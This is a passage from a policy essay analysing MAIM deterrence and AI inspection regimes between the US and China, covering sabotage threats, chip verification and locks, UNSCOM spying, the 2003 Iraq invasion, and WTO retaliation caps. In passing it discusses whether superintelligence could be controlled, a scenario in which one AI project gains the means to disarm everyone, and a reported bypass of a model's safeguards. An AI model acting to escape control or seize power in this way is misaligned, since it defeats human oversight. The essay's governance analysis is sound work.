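Arnold expects both false alarms and missed advances. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing ahead, and trigger sabotage plans when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might miss a new model design. He thinks fear of missing an advance would push governments to act on false alarms, because a government that believes its rival is about to attack has a reason to attack first.

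An example with invented numbers shows how much inspection could help. Suppose a government rates the harm from letting a real bid for dominance succeed at 100, and the harm from attacking a site at 10, whether or not the site is innocent. It would then attack whenever it put the chance of a real bid above 10 per cent. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, ten of them in breach, a single flag meant a 31 per cent chance of a violation, so this government would attack every flagged site, including about 20 harmless ones. If it waited for a second, independent flag, it would on average attack fewer than one harmless site.

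So Hendrycks and colleagues have good reason to say that inspection prevents mistaken attacks. But it helps least when a government is most suspicious. A government that suspects that one site in ten is dangerous will still see a 34 per cent chance of danger at a site that fails one test and passes the other, and will attack it anyway.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they reply that any race to superintelligence would have these dangers and that MAIM at least reduces them through clear warnings and transparency. That is a fair answer if the alternative is an unmanaged race. But the threats are supposed to bring about the inspections that would let rivals see more, so rivals would have to begin making threats while they could still see very little. MAIM would therefore help least in the early years, when the danger would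 be greatest.

### Whether the threat would change anyone's mind

The other critics doubt that threats of sabotage would restrain a determined government. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting an AI programme is about as bad for a state as having a rival sabotage it. The state loses the programme either way, so it may as well continue and hope to keep it. David Abecassis likewise thinks that an attack wouldn't harm a determined rival enough to stop it racing.

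Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would still be useful against a state that kept racing. It would have to spend money protecting its project, might avoid the riskiest kinds of research, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a weaker claim than deterrence, since the state would still be racing, only more slowly. They could have made the stronger reply that inspection gives the threatened state a third option. It could admit inspectors, give up the recursion and keep everything else, and so lose far less than if it lost the whole programme. That would answer the RAND objection, provided a state that accepted inspection could count on its rival to leave it alone.

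In a joint critique, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the danger itself. The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so it isn't obvious that either could gain a decisive lead. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubt that governments would see far enough ahead to take drastic action. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could quickly turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They add that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare ways to disrupt them as part of their ordinary work. This last point is weaker than they suggest, because a plan gives a government leverage only if its rival knows that the plan exists and might be used.

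The same difficulty affects the argument about attribution. Wildeford and Delaney say that nuclear deterrence works partly because a country knows who attacked it, and that a victim of AI sabotage might not know. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works through pre-emption and doesn't depend on retaliation, so a state may hold back for fear of sabotage even if nobody could trace it. That fear may be enough to make a government cautious but not to win inspections, because a government that denies having sabotaged anything can't offer to stop in return for access. The covert methods that Hendrycks and colleagues favour because they cause little diplomatic trouble are therefore the hardest to trade for inspections.

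Abecassis also argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it were that fast. But at the tenfold speed-up their own side uses as an illustration, a government that took three months to confirm its suspicions would find that its rival had made two and a half years of progress. Earlier red lines would give more warning, but they would be harder to agree on because they would ban work that is common today.

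RAND's team also worries about premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat is self-defence, not aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing the others. They have a point if the target is seeking dominance. But each government would decide that for itself, and a state attacked by mistake would see the attack as aggression.

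Finally, critics say that MAIM can't work without clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often relies on vague red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable."

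A country can tell when its power grid has failed, but a recursion would happen inside another country's buildings, where it would be harder to detect. Courts decide what "reasonable" means in law, whereas under MAIM each government would judge for itself. A vague threshold may still make a rival cautious, but an inspectorate could not certify that a project had kept to it. States that wanted inspection would therefore have to define the threshold precisely.

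### Opening a site or hiding it

A state that lets inspectors into a data centre also shows them how to attack it, because they learn which buildings matter, how the site gets its power and where its weak points are. Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage as beginning with espionage, because an attacker has to know what to target. A rival's inspectors would collect much the same information with the host's permission.

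Opening the site to inspectors is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an attack enough. Suppose an innocent state would lose 100 if a rival destroyed its project. If it refuses inspection, there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival attacks by mistake, and such an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working, so the state's expected loss is 10. If it admits inspectors, it loses 3 in leaked secrets, and an attack informed by what they saw would have a 90 per cent chance of working.

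| Chance of attack after admitting inspectors | Expected loss from attack | Total loss, with leaked secrets | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 12 | Refuse |
| 5% | 4.5 | 7.5 | Admit |
| 1% | 0.9 | 3.9 | Admit |

The innocent state should admit inspectors only if inspection cuts the chance of attack from 20 per cent to below about 8 per cent. A binding promise not to attack certified sites might achieve that. It would also help if inspectors reported only a verdict and kept the site's layout from their governments, because a later attack would then be less likely to succeed. But a cautious government with nothing to hide would still refuse inspections if its rival treated each one as another source of intelligence.

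A state seeking dominance would refuse inspection, since inspectors would confirm its rival's fears. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think that refusal would be informative, and that a state which fortified its project and ignored demands for transparency would give "ample confirmation" of hostile intentions. Refusal would confirm hostile intentions only if few innocent states refused. Suppose that 10 projects in 100 are bids for dominance and all of them turn inspectors away, while 30 per cent of the innocent ones do so to protect commercial or military secrets. Of the 37 that refuse, 27 are innocent. A government that attacked every project that refused would be wrong in nearly three cases out of four.

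Hendrycks and colleagues might reply that both sides are meant to stay exposed, so that neither can safely bid for dominance. They cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable, and they want similar understandings against fortifying data centres. But under nuclear deterrence a country could bear being exposed because it expected to be able to strike back after an attack. A government whose AI project had been wrecked might retaliate against its rival's data centres, but it would still have lost the project, and it would have done better to attack first.

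The exposure wouldn't be equal either. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones. Washington would then learn a lot from inspections, and Beijing would learn less. In July 2026, former American officials publicly defended AI safety talks with China, arguing that the talks gave Washington insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to say less at the next meeting.

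Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The strikes left inspectors with less access. The comparison is limited, though, because Iran couldn't threaten an equivalent American programme in return, as China could.

A large AI cluster would be harder to hide than Iran's uranium was, because it needs a great deal of power and cooling. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, though Koopmanschap and Barten were less sure about well-hidden ones. A threat of sabotage aimed at the biggest and most visible sites would give developers a reason to use several smaller ones instead, if they could manage with them.

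### What happened between Washington and Beijing in 2026

Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote MAIM with two others and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on superintelligence on 22 November 2026. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, and called on researchers to depart from the default path. The passages that VOA quotes don't mention sabotage or inspection, but they cast doubt on the last step of the MAIM path, in which states build superintelligence slowly and under supervision. Joint supervisors might fully agree with each other and still be unable to control it.

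Meanwhile, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a new round of AI safety talks at a Beijing summit in May, and their negotiators discussed AI alongside trade in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly on the dialogue's name and the timing of the next exchange. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November". The Chinese State Council called it the AI Dialogue and said "in November".

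In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said the dialogue should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He expected it to make progress when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. At the summit both leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November or the two governments counted the leaders' meeting as the promised exchange.

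The most specific result was a promise about military AI. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In a single sentence, Bessent described it as covering "any military decisions" and then as barring AI from acting alone in "major military actions". The gap between those descriptions could include most of what armies use AI for. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure AI stays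 under human control.

The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which makes a bilateral arrangement more likely than an international inspectorate, at least while he is president.

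These events match only peripheral parts of the MAIM path. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted rivals to explain their intentions so that neither would misread the other, and the dialogue and the incident channel serve that purpose. But neither government has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects or asked to inspect them. Washington has applied pressure through chip controls, and Bessent still describes keeping the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. MAIM's supporters can say that it is too early to judge the theory, since Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to take superintelligence more seriously as they come to understand it. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test for now.

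The incident channel would be less useful if governments adopted MAIM. It depends on each side believing what the other reports, and covert sabotage works best when it looks like an ordinary fault. If a Chinese training run failed for no clear reason, Beijing could ask Washington about it, but it would have little reason to believe an American denial once both countries had said they were ready to disrupt each other's projects. Inspectors with access to the site's records might be able to tell an accident from an attack, but neither government has yet proposed giving them that access. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still to settle.

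## Whether inspectors without enforcement powers limit the concentration of power

A government that let inspectors into its AI data centres would want to know how much power it was giving up. Supporters of separating inspection from enforcement argue that inspectors without soldiers, sanctions or powerful AI of their own could not become a world government, and that their mistakes would do little harm until several governments acted on them.

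### The fear of an armed authority

Some of the strongest warnings against letting an international body use force come from opponents of a long pause in AI development. In *The possibility of an indefinite pause*, Barnett (2023) compares a worldwide pause to efforts to end tax havens. Most governments would like to end them, but they survive because a country that cuts its tax rate attracts money from the others. A country that broke a pause could gain far more, and Barnett thinks that probably only a world government could hold every country to one for long. That government might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

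It would also have to watch a great many people. Barnett infers from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that about 10²⁴ operations should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban on making hardware raised it by 1,000 per cent, it could fall back to its earlier level in about a decade. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Barnett argues that stopping them would take a police force that suppressed what people ordinarily regard as free speech. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need "a global police state", though he is unsure. He would prefer even that to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he doesn't think the evidence for one is strong enough.

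*AI pause will likely backfire* treats "permanent global tyranny" as an existential risk in its own right. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", a shared laboratory modelled on the European physics centre, and warns that in the worst case it could help an oppressive or illegitimate government monopolise the technology. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how whoever ran a single AI project could end up governing the world in practice, even if nobody had planned it. If progress were fast enough, the first project to build a human-level AI could soon have a superintelligence, and with it the means to raise an army or disarm everyone else. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on how fast and how concentrated AI progress turns out to be.

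An inspectorate without troops or a frontier model could take neither path. Its errors would also be less likely to cause a disaster, because it would first have to convince governments to act. An armed authority that misread a power meter could attack an innocent data centre on its own. Suppose that ten governments trade with the accused state, that each has a 30 per cent chance of believing a mistaken finding, and that the finding does serious harm only if at least six of them act on it.

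| How the ten governments decide | Chance that at least six act on a mistaken finding |
|---|---|
| Each checks the finding for itself | 5% |
| Five of them copy a sixth | 30% |
| All have promised to follow the inspectorate | 100% |

When governments check findings independently, they can also fail to act on correct ones. If ten governments each had a 60 per cent chance of accepting a true finding, six or more would act on it only 63 per cent of the time. This is the best argument for giving an international body enforcement powers, and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a version of it. The paper expects collective enforcement to become indispensable in the long run because AI will shift power between states and tempt them to cheat. It favours an international organisation with binding authority to make rules, enforce them and settle disputes, but concedes that states will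 at first be reluctant to hand over such decisions. Such an organisation would deal with cheats more reliably. But if it were strong enough to overpower any state that cheated, no state could easily stop it from abusing its position.

### Certificates that countries can't do without

An inspectorate without enforcement powers could still become powerful if countries needed its certificates to trade or buy chips. Reason's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* objects that an agency able to punish people for using AI in unapproved ways would create expert power that is easily abused. The same objection could also apply to inspectors who can't punish anyone but can block a country's chip purchases by withholding a certificate.

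Baker and colleagues give a reason to expect certificates of this kind. The United States controls exports of high-end chips to more than a dozen countries, and these controls block harmless uses along with military ones. If inspectors could verify how buyers used the chips, the United States could let its companies sell more of them without giving up the security aims behind the controls. A country that now gets no advanced chips might get some. But it would then depend on the inspectors' continued approval, and a late finding could hurt it as much as an unfavourable one.

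Supporters can reply that exporting governments already have this power and use it without any inspectorate. With certification, an exporter that wanted to refuse a sale on security grounds would have to contradict a published finding, which is more embarrassing than refusing without explanation. The exporter could still make its own assessment, as the American aviation regulator does with foreign airlines.

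Leaving enforcement to states limits the inspectors' power only while governments use their freedom to decide how to respond to findings. If exporting states always followed the inspectors, the inspectorate would in effect be making trade policy, but if they routinely second-guessed the inspectors, a certificate would carry little weight. The threat of a response also deters cheating only when states act on findings fairly reliably. So the better this arrangement deters cheating, the more influence its inspectors have.

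### American spies among the UN inspectors in Iraq

Inspectors also learn secrets, and governments may place their own agents among them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its remaining missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq did not cooperate, and Time reported in 1999 that the inspectors turned from monitoring to spying to find what it was hiding.

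American and UN officials acknowledged part of this. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that inspectors in 1996 and 1997 carried commercial equipment that captured the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces. The recordings went by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), American officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' work and denied collecting it to help overthrow Saddam.

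It is less clear who ran the operation. Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM, said the UN did, and Scott Ritter, a senior UNSCOM inspector, agreed. But according to a press report reproduced by Global Policy Forum, Ritter said that in March 1998 the United States pressed British and Israeli intelligence to stop helping and took over the eavesdropping itself.

A more serious charge followed in March 1999, when Gellman (1999), citing government employees and documents, reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in the UN teams for three years. They did so to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge or benefit. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, technicians hid antennas in the teams' equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units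 that were unrelated to banned weapons. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether it had hidden the operation from UNSCOM. Officials therefore confirmed the operation against Saddam's security forces, but the evidence for the one hidden from UNSCOM comes from Gellman's unnamed sources and documents.

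UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never went back. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, whose staff were UN employees and not experts on loan from governments. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM long before the reports of spying, so the scandal alone doesn't explain UNSCOM's end. But the reports supported Iraq's complaints about spies and gave other governments a reason to be wary of inspectors.

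UNSCOM's lack of weapons did not stop the United States from using its inspections to spy. The United States had its own spies and bombers, and the inspection teams gave the spies access that they could not easily have got otherwise. An AI inspectorate could guard against this by employing its own staff, as UNSCOM's successor did, and by letting hosts accompany inspectors everywhere, as nuclear arms control treaties do. Baker and colleagues also propose letting the host limit how much data the inspectors' devices send out.

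Spies can hide their tools in devices as well as on people. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that two rival blocs each make a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. But a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model, and the same sampling would miss that device 999 times in 1,000.

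Some of the secrets inspectors learned would be about people, because the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to check its ban on certain AI research. MIRI's researchers think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They want the ban because the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, inspectors who began by watching clusters of 16 H100s would have to watch single chips within three years. Inspectors would have to choose between monitoring researchers now and monitoring ordinary computers later.

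An inspectorate without enforcement powers addresses only part of Barnett's fear. It wouldn't arrest anyone, but its files would help any government that wanted to make arrests. MIRI's researchers propose narrow authority, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards. These would restrain the international body more than an authoritarian member state, which could question its own scientists in the treaty's name and keep whatever it learned.

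### Chips that verify and block

A chip that can prove what work it has done may also be able to refuse work. Baker and colleagues describe "compliance-locked" chips, which would not run forbidden jobs. One version would slow down unless it regularly received a signed confirmation from the verifying party that it was following the rules. This would help with hidden data centres, which would soon be useless without confirmations. But it would also give the verifying party an off-switch for another country's computers, so the same body would both verify and enforce.

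Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. With licensed chips, this depends on how many signatures a chip needs to keep running. Suppose five states each hold a key that can sign a licence. If a chip needs all five signatures, any one state can shut it down, as either rival could with a joint off-switch. If it needs only one, it shuts down only if all five refuse. Aarne and Petrie propose the one-signature version because disabling anyone's chips would then require a consensus among the major states.

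| How the chip is set up | Who can stop it |
|---|---|
| It only produces evidence | Nobody, through the chip |
| It needs a licence from its own state, and inspectors see each request | Its own state |
| It needs a licence from any one of five states | All five states together |
| It needs a licence from each of the five states | Any one of the five states |

If one signature were enough, each of the five keyholding states could always license its own chips, so the lock would never stop them or any country with an ally among them. Multi-party approval would limit power by preventing a single state from disabling another's economy, but countries with no ally among the five would still be exposed.

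The second arrangement in the table, which Baker and colleagues describe as "visibility but not veto power", comes closest to a divided design. A state would use a small set of approved chips to issue licences for its own chips. Inspectors would monitor all communication with that set, so they would learn of every licence but could not refuse any. Someone might sabotage the licensing chips to cut off the state's computing, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the state keep spares in highly secure places.

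Aarne and Petrie see a danger in ruleset-based agreements, in which only the participating states together could change the chips' rules. One state might secretly find a flaw that freed its own chips, then refuse to sign the fix, becoming the only state not bound by the rules. They think even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to key states. To limit abuse by the states that write the rules, they suggest that chips should always allow small clusters to run anything, and that certain kinds of work, once approved, should stay approved permanently.

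They are less worried about chips that only produce evidence. The owner would always know what was being verified and could refuse, so in their view governments would gain little new power to restrict anyone. Refusing may be harder than this suggests, since other states could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. A software update could also make a chip that only reports start blocking, so the states would need the same multi-party rule for updates.

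### Force stays with the strongest states

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could take advanced AI away from users worldwide without any inspectorate. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and the public got Fable 5 back 18 days later. This account comes from *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

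Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Bessent. The government acted within about a day. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Rasser could not establish whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim. It isn't settled whether export law covers a foreigner's use of a model that stays on American servers, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the Pentagon since March over limits on the use of its models. Rasser thinks that, whether or not the order was retaliation, the government lacked any trusted process for testing such a claim and choosing a proportionate remedy.

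An international inspectorate could have tested the claim and published its findings. That might have embarrassed the US government if the claim was weak, but the government would have kept the power to cut off the models, and foreign users would still have had no say. Combining international inspection with national enforcement leaves this kind of power with the states that already hold it. MIRI's draft would also give the United States and China the only two initial seats on the governing council.

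MIRI's researchers accept that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the present course is worse. They write that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Halting its development would at least give governments time to set up proper institutions. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. Anyone who doubts either point would see the two strongest AI powers running a new system for tracking chips and researchers to guard against a danger that may never arise.

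Critics of a world authority can still accept the concentration of power in a few states. The R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* calls control of AI through a global regulatory authority "both unwise and unlikely to work", because no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries advance. R Street wants the American government to cooperate with other countries and match its adversaries' technological capabilities. This policy avoids a world regulator, but other countries would still depend on the restraint of the leading states.

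An inspectorate would give weaker states information, since most lack the satellites or spies to check an American or Chinese claim about a rival's data centre. An independent finding could give them grounds to refuse to join sanctions based on a false accusation. But they could still do little to stop a strong state from acting alone, as the American withdrawal from the Iran deal showed.

### Who pays the inspectors and who appoints them

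Whether weaker states can trust an inspectorate's findings depends on who controls it. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board of Governors appoints the director general for four years with the approval of the General Conference, where all member states sit. The staff may not take instructions from any government. The General Conference elects 22 of the Board's 35 members. The outgoing Board chooses the other 13, mainly from the states most advanced in nuclear technology, so the leading nuclear powers keep their seats in practice.

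Each Board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, not counting abstentions. No state has a veto, so the Board could refer Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 over Russian and Chinese opposition. The June 2025 finding against Iran passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. If 15 of the 19 states in favour had abstained too, it would still have passed by 4 votes to 3. An AI inspectorate could require a minimum number of votes in favour, which would make findings harder to pass but also harder to dismiss.

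Forethought prefers fixed, weighted votes for a joint AI project because, if every country had one vote, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Weighted votes are also meant to make the arrangement acceptable to the US government. They make more sense for a project that its members pay for and run than for an inspectorate's findings of fact, because a country's size doesn't improve its judgement of the evidence.

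States can also influence inspectors through funding. The United States has long paid about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and Board decisions on the size of the budget need a two-thirds majority. If the United States stopped paying, the other members would have to contribute a third more to keep the same budget. An AI inspectorate that relied on Washington and Beijing for 40 per cent each would be far more vulnerable to losing a contributor. If either withdrew, the remaining members would have to pay two-thirds more, and the largest remaining contributor would be the rival of the state that had left.

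A fee on each registered chip would make the inspectorate less dependent on annual decisions by finance ministries. A $30 fee on chips that cost $30,000 each would raise $30 million for every million new chips. Chip-making countries would have to collect the fee and pass it on, so they would gain some of the leverage that the large contributors had lost.

Funding by AI companies would raise a different problem by giving them influence over inspectors. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until the summer of 2026, has been working on an AI standards body that would be run as a public-private partnership. Ramos argues in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that this arrangement would give companies too much influence over how the body is run and financed. She also asks who would choose the "embedded evaluators" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to place inside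 AI companies.

Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed independent evaluations, mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. If these countries funded the agency and appointed its head, neither the United States nor China could control it through money or staff. But its inspectors would still need both governments' permission to enter most of the important data centres.

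## Rules that could keep national responses from being arbitrary

In 1946 Baruch proposed that governments fix penalties in advance and give up their vetoes over them, but neither proposal was adopted. States have since accepted weaker limits on how they punish each other in trade and banking. An AI agreement might borrow from those limits, so that governments keep control of sanctions and armies but can't use them arbitrarily.

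### Five tests of a response

A response to a breach is arbitrary when it depends more on what the responding government wants than on what the accused state did. Five questions help to identify one:

- Like cases: would another state that did the same thing face the same response?
- Notice: could the accused state have known beforehand what would follow?
- Proportion: does the response match the seriousness of the breach?
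- Reasons: has the responding government said publicly which breach it is answering, and on what evidence?
- Review: can anyone independent examine the response and have it changed?

These are tests of fairness. A response could pass all of them and still come too late to stop the violation.

### The invasion of Iraq

In 2003 the United States and Britain went to war over Iraq's weapons before the inspectors had reached a conclusion. On 8 November 2002 the Security Council had unanimously passed Resolution 1441, in which it offered Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, threatened "serious consequences", and asked for reports of further breaches so that it could assess them. Inspectors from the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the commission that had replaced UNSCOM, resumed inspections on 27 November after a gap of four years.

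Hans Blix, who ran UNMOVIC, told the Council on 7 March 2003 that his teams could inspect sites all over Iraq without notice (*Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, 2003). Iraq had so far destroyed 34 of its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the permitted range. But it had handed over few new documents, and only ten of the 38 people asked to give private interviews had accepted the inspectors' terms. Blix estimated that the remaining work would take months, not weeks or years.

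The same day, Mohamed ElBaradei reported in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that 218 inspections at 141 sites had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He added that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that inspections would continue.

Blix recounted in his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003) that the inspectors left Iraq on 18 March and the war began the next day. On the day the war began, he presented the Council with a work programme of twelve key tasks for inspectors who had already left.

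Sir John Chilcot, who led the British inquiry into the Iraq war, set out the sequence of decisions in his *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016). President Bush decided in December 2002, within about five weeks of the inspectors' return, that inspections would not achieve what he wanted and that the United States would attack early in 2003. By the end of January Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had accepted a timetable for war by mid-March. The two governments sought a second resolution stating that Iraq had missed its final opportunity, but by 12 March it was clear they would not get a majority. On 14 March the British attorney general asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches. Blair did so the next day, although the inspectors had made no such finding. Chilcot found the precise basis for Blair's decision unclear.

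Defenders of the invasion have a case on the narrow question of compliance. The Council had demanded immediate cooperation, and Blix said that Iraq's recent efforts, three to four months after the resolution, did not meet that standard. He also thought that strong outside pressure might well explain his inspectors' good access. The threat of war probably did help them, and no government can keep an invasion force waiting indefinitely. But Blix was asking for months, and the governments that had threatened war attacked before his inspectors could finish their work.

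Iraq had only vague notice, since the "serious consequences" it was warned of could mean anything from more sanctions to an invasion. Britain gave reasons, but Chilcot concluded that it had presented the intelligence with unjustified certainty. He also judged that Saddam posed no imminent threat and that containment could have continued for some time, so it is hard to call the invasion proportionate. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors that same winter and was not invaded. Chilcot's review came thirteen years after the invasion, and he took no view on the war's legality because only a recognised court could settle that.

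### Capped retaliation in trade disputes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets an injured state retaliate but limits how much. When one member complains about another's trade rules, a panel decides whether those rules break WTO agreements. A member that loses, and loses any appeal, must change its rules. If it doesn't, the winner can ask to retaliate, usually with tariffs. Under the dispute rules (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), retaliation is a "last resort" and needs authorisation. The members grant it unless all of them, including the state that asked, agree to refuse. The loser therefore can't block retaliation alone, but it can ask arbitrators whether the proposed amount matches the harm.

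The United States and four Latin American countries fought such a case against the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, over bananas. The Communities gave favourable terms to bananas from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, at the expense of American companies such as Chiquita. After losing the original case, the Communities brought in new rules at the start of 1999, which the complainants argued were still illegal. On 14 January the United States asked to retaliate against $520 million of European trade a year. The arbitrators' decision, the WTO's *European Communities* (1999), set the limit at $191.4 million, about 37 per cent of the request. The European Commission's *WT/DS27* gives the same dollar figures and dates the authorisation to 19 April 1999.

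The arbitrators reached their figure by comparing the existing rules with a hypothetical lawful system. They kept the volume and price of bananas the same in both, and worked out how much of the wholesale business and how many import licences American firms would have held under the lawful one. The United States had calculated its losses against four other versions, with results from $326.9 million to $619.8 million, so the answer depended heavily on which version was used. Spamann's *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice* disputes the usual assumption that retaliation of an "equivalent" amount restores a balance between the two sides.

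Even an imprecise cap changed what a powerful government did. Washington had threatened 100 per cent tariffs on a long list of European luxuries, from Scottish cashmere to French handbags, and after the ruling officials planned to cut the list sharply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banana War Costs U.S., WTO Finds*. They also treated the ruling as a vindication because the arbitrators had agreed that the European rules were still unlawful, which may have made the smaller sum easier to accept. But the cap came late. According to a later WTO panel report, the European Communities complained that American customs had made importers post bonds against 100 per cent duties on the full $520 million of goods since 3 March, more than a month before the decision.

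The arbitrators also had to deal with secrets, as an AI tribunal would. The United States wanted to submit confidential company data under special protection, but the Communities objected to the procedure and refused to receive the data. The arbitrators went ahead, reasoning that otherwise any party could stop a case by refusing to take part. They then based their calculation on information that wasn't confidential. A state accused of hiding a training run would probably try the same tactic.

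Since 2019 this system has worked only in part. The United States accused the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, of overstepping its mandate and blocked the appointment of new members until it could no longer function. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the United States blocked the selection process for the 100th time on 25 September 2026. A WTO member that loses a case can now appeal to a body that cannot hear it, and the ruling never reaches the stage at which the loser must comply. This gives losing members back the veto over retaliation that the drafters had removed. The director of the WTO's legal division has counted 25 of these "appeals into the void", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

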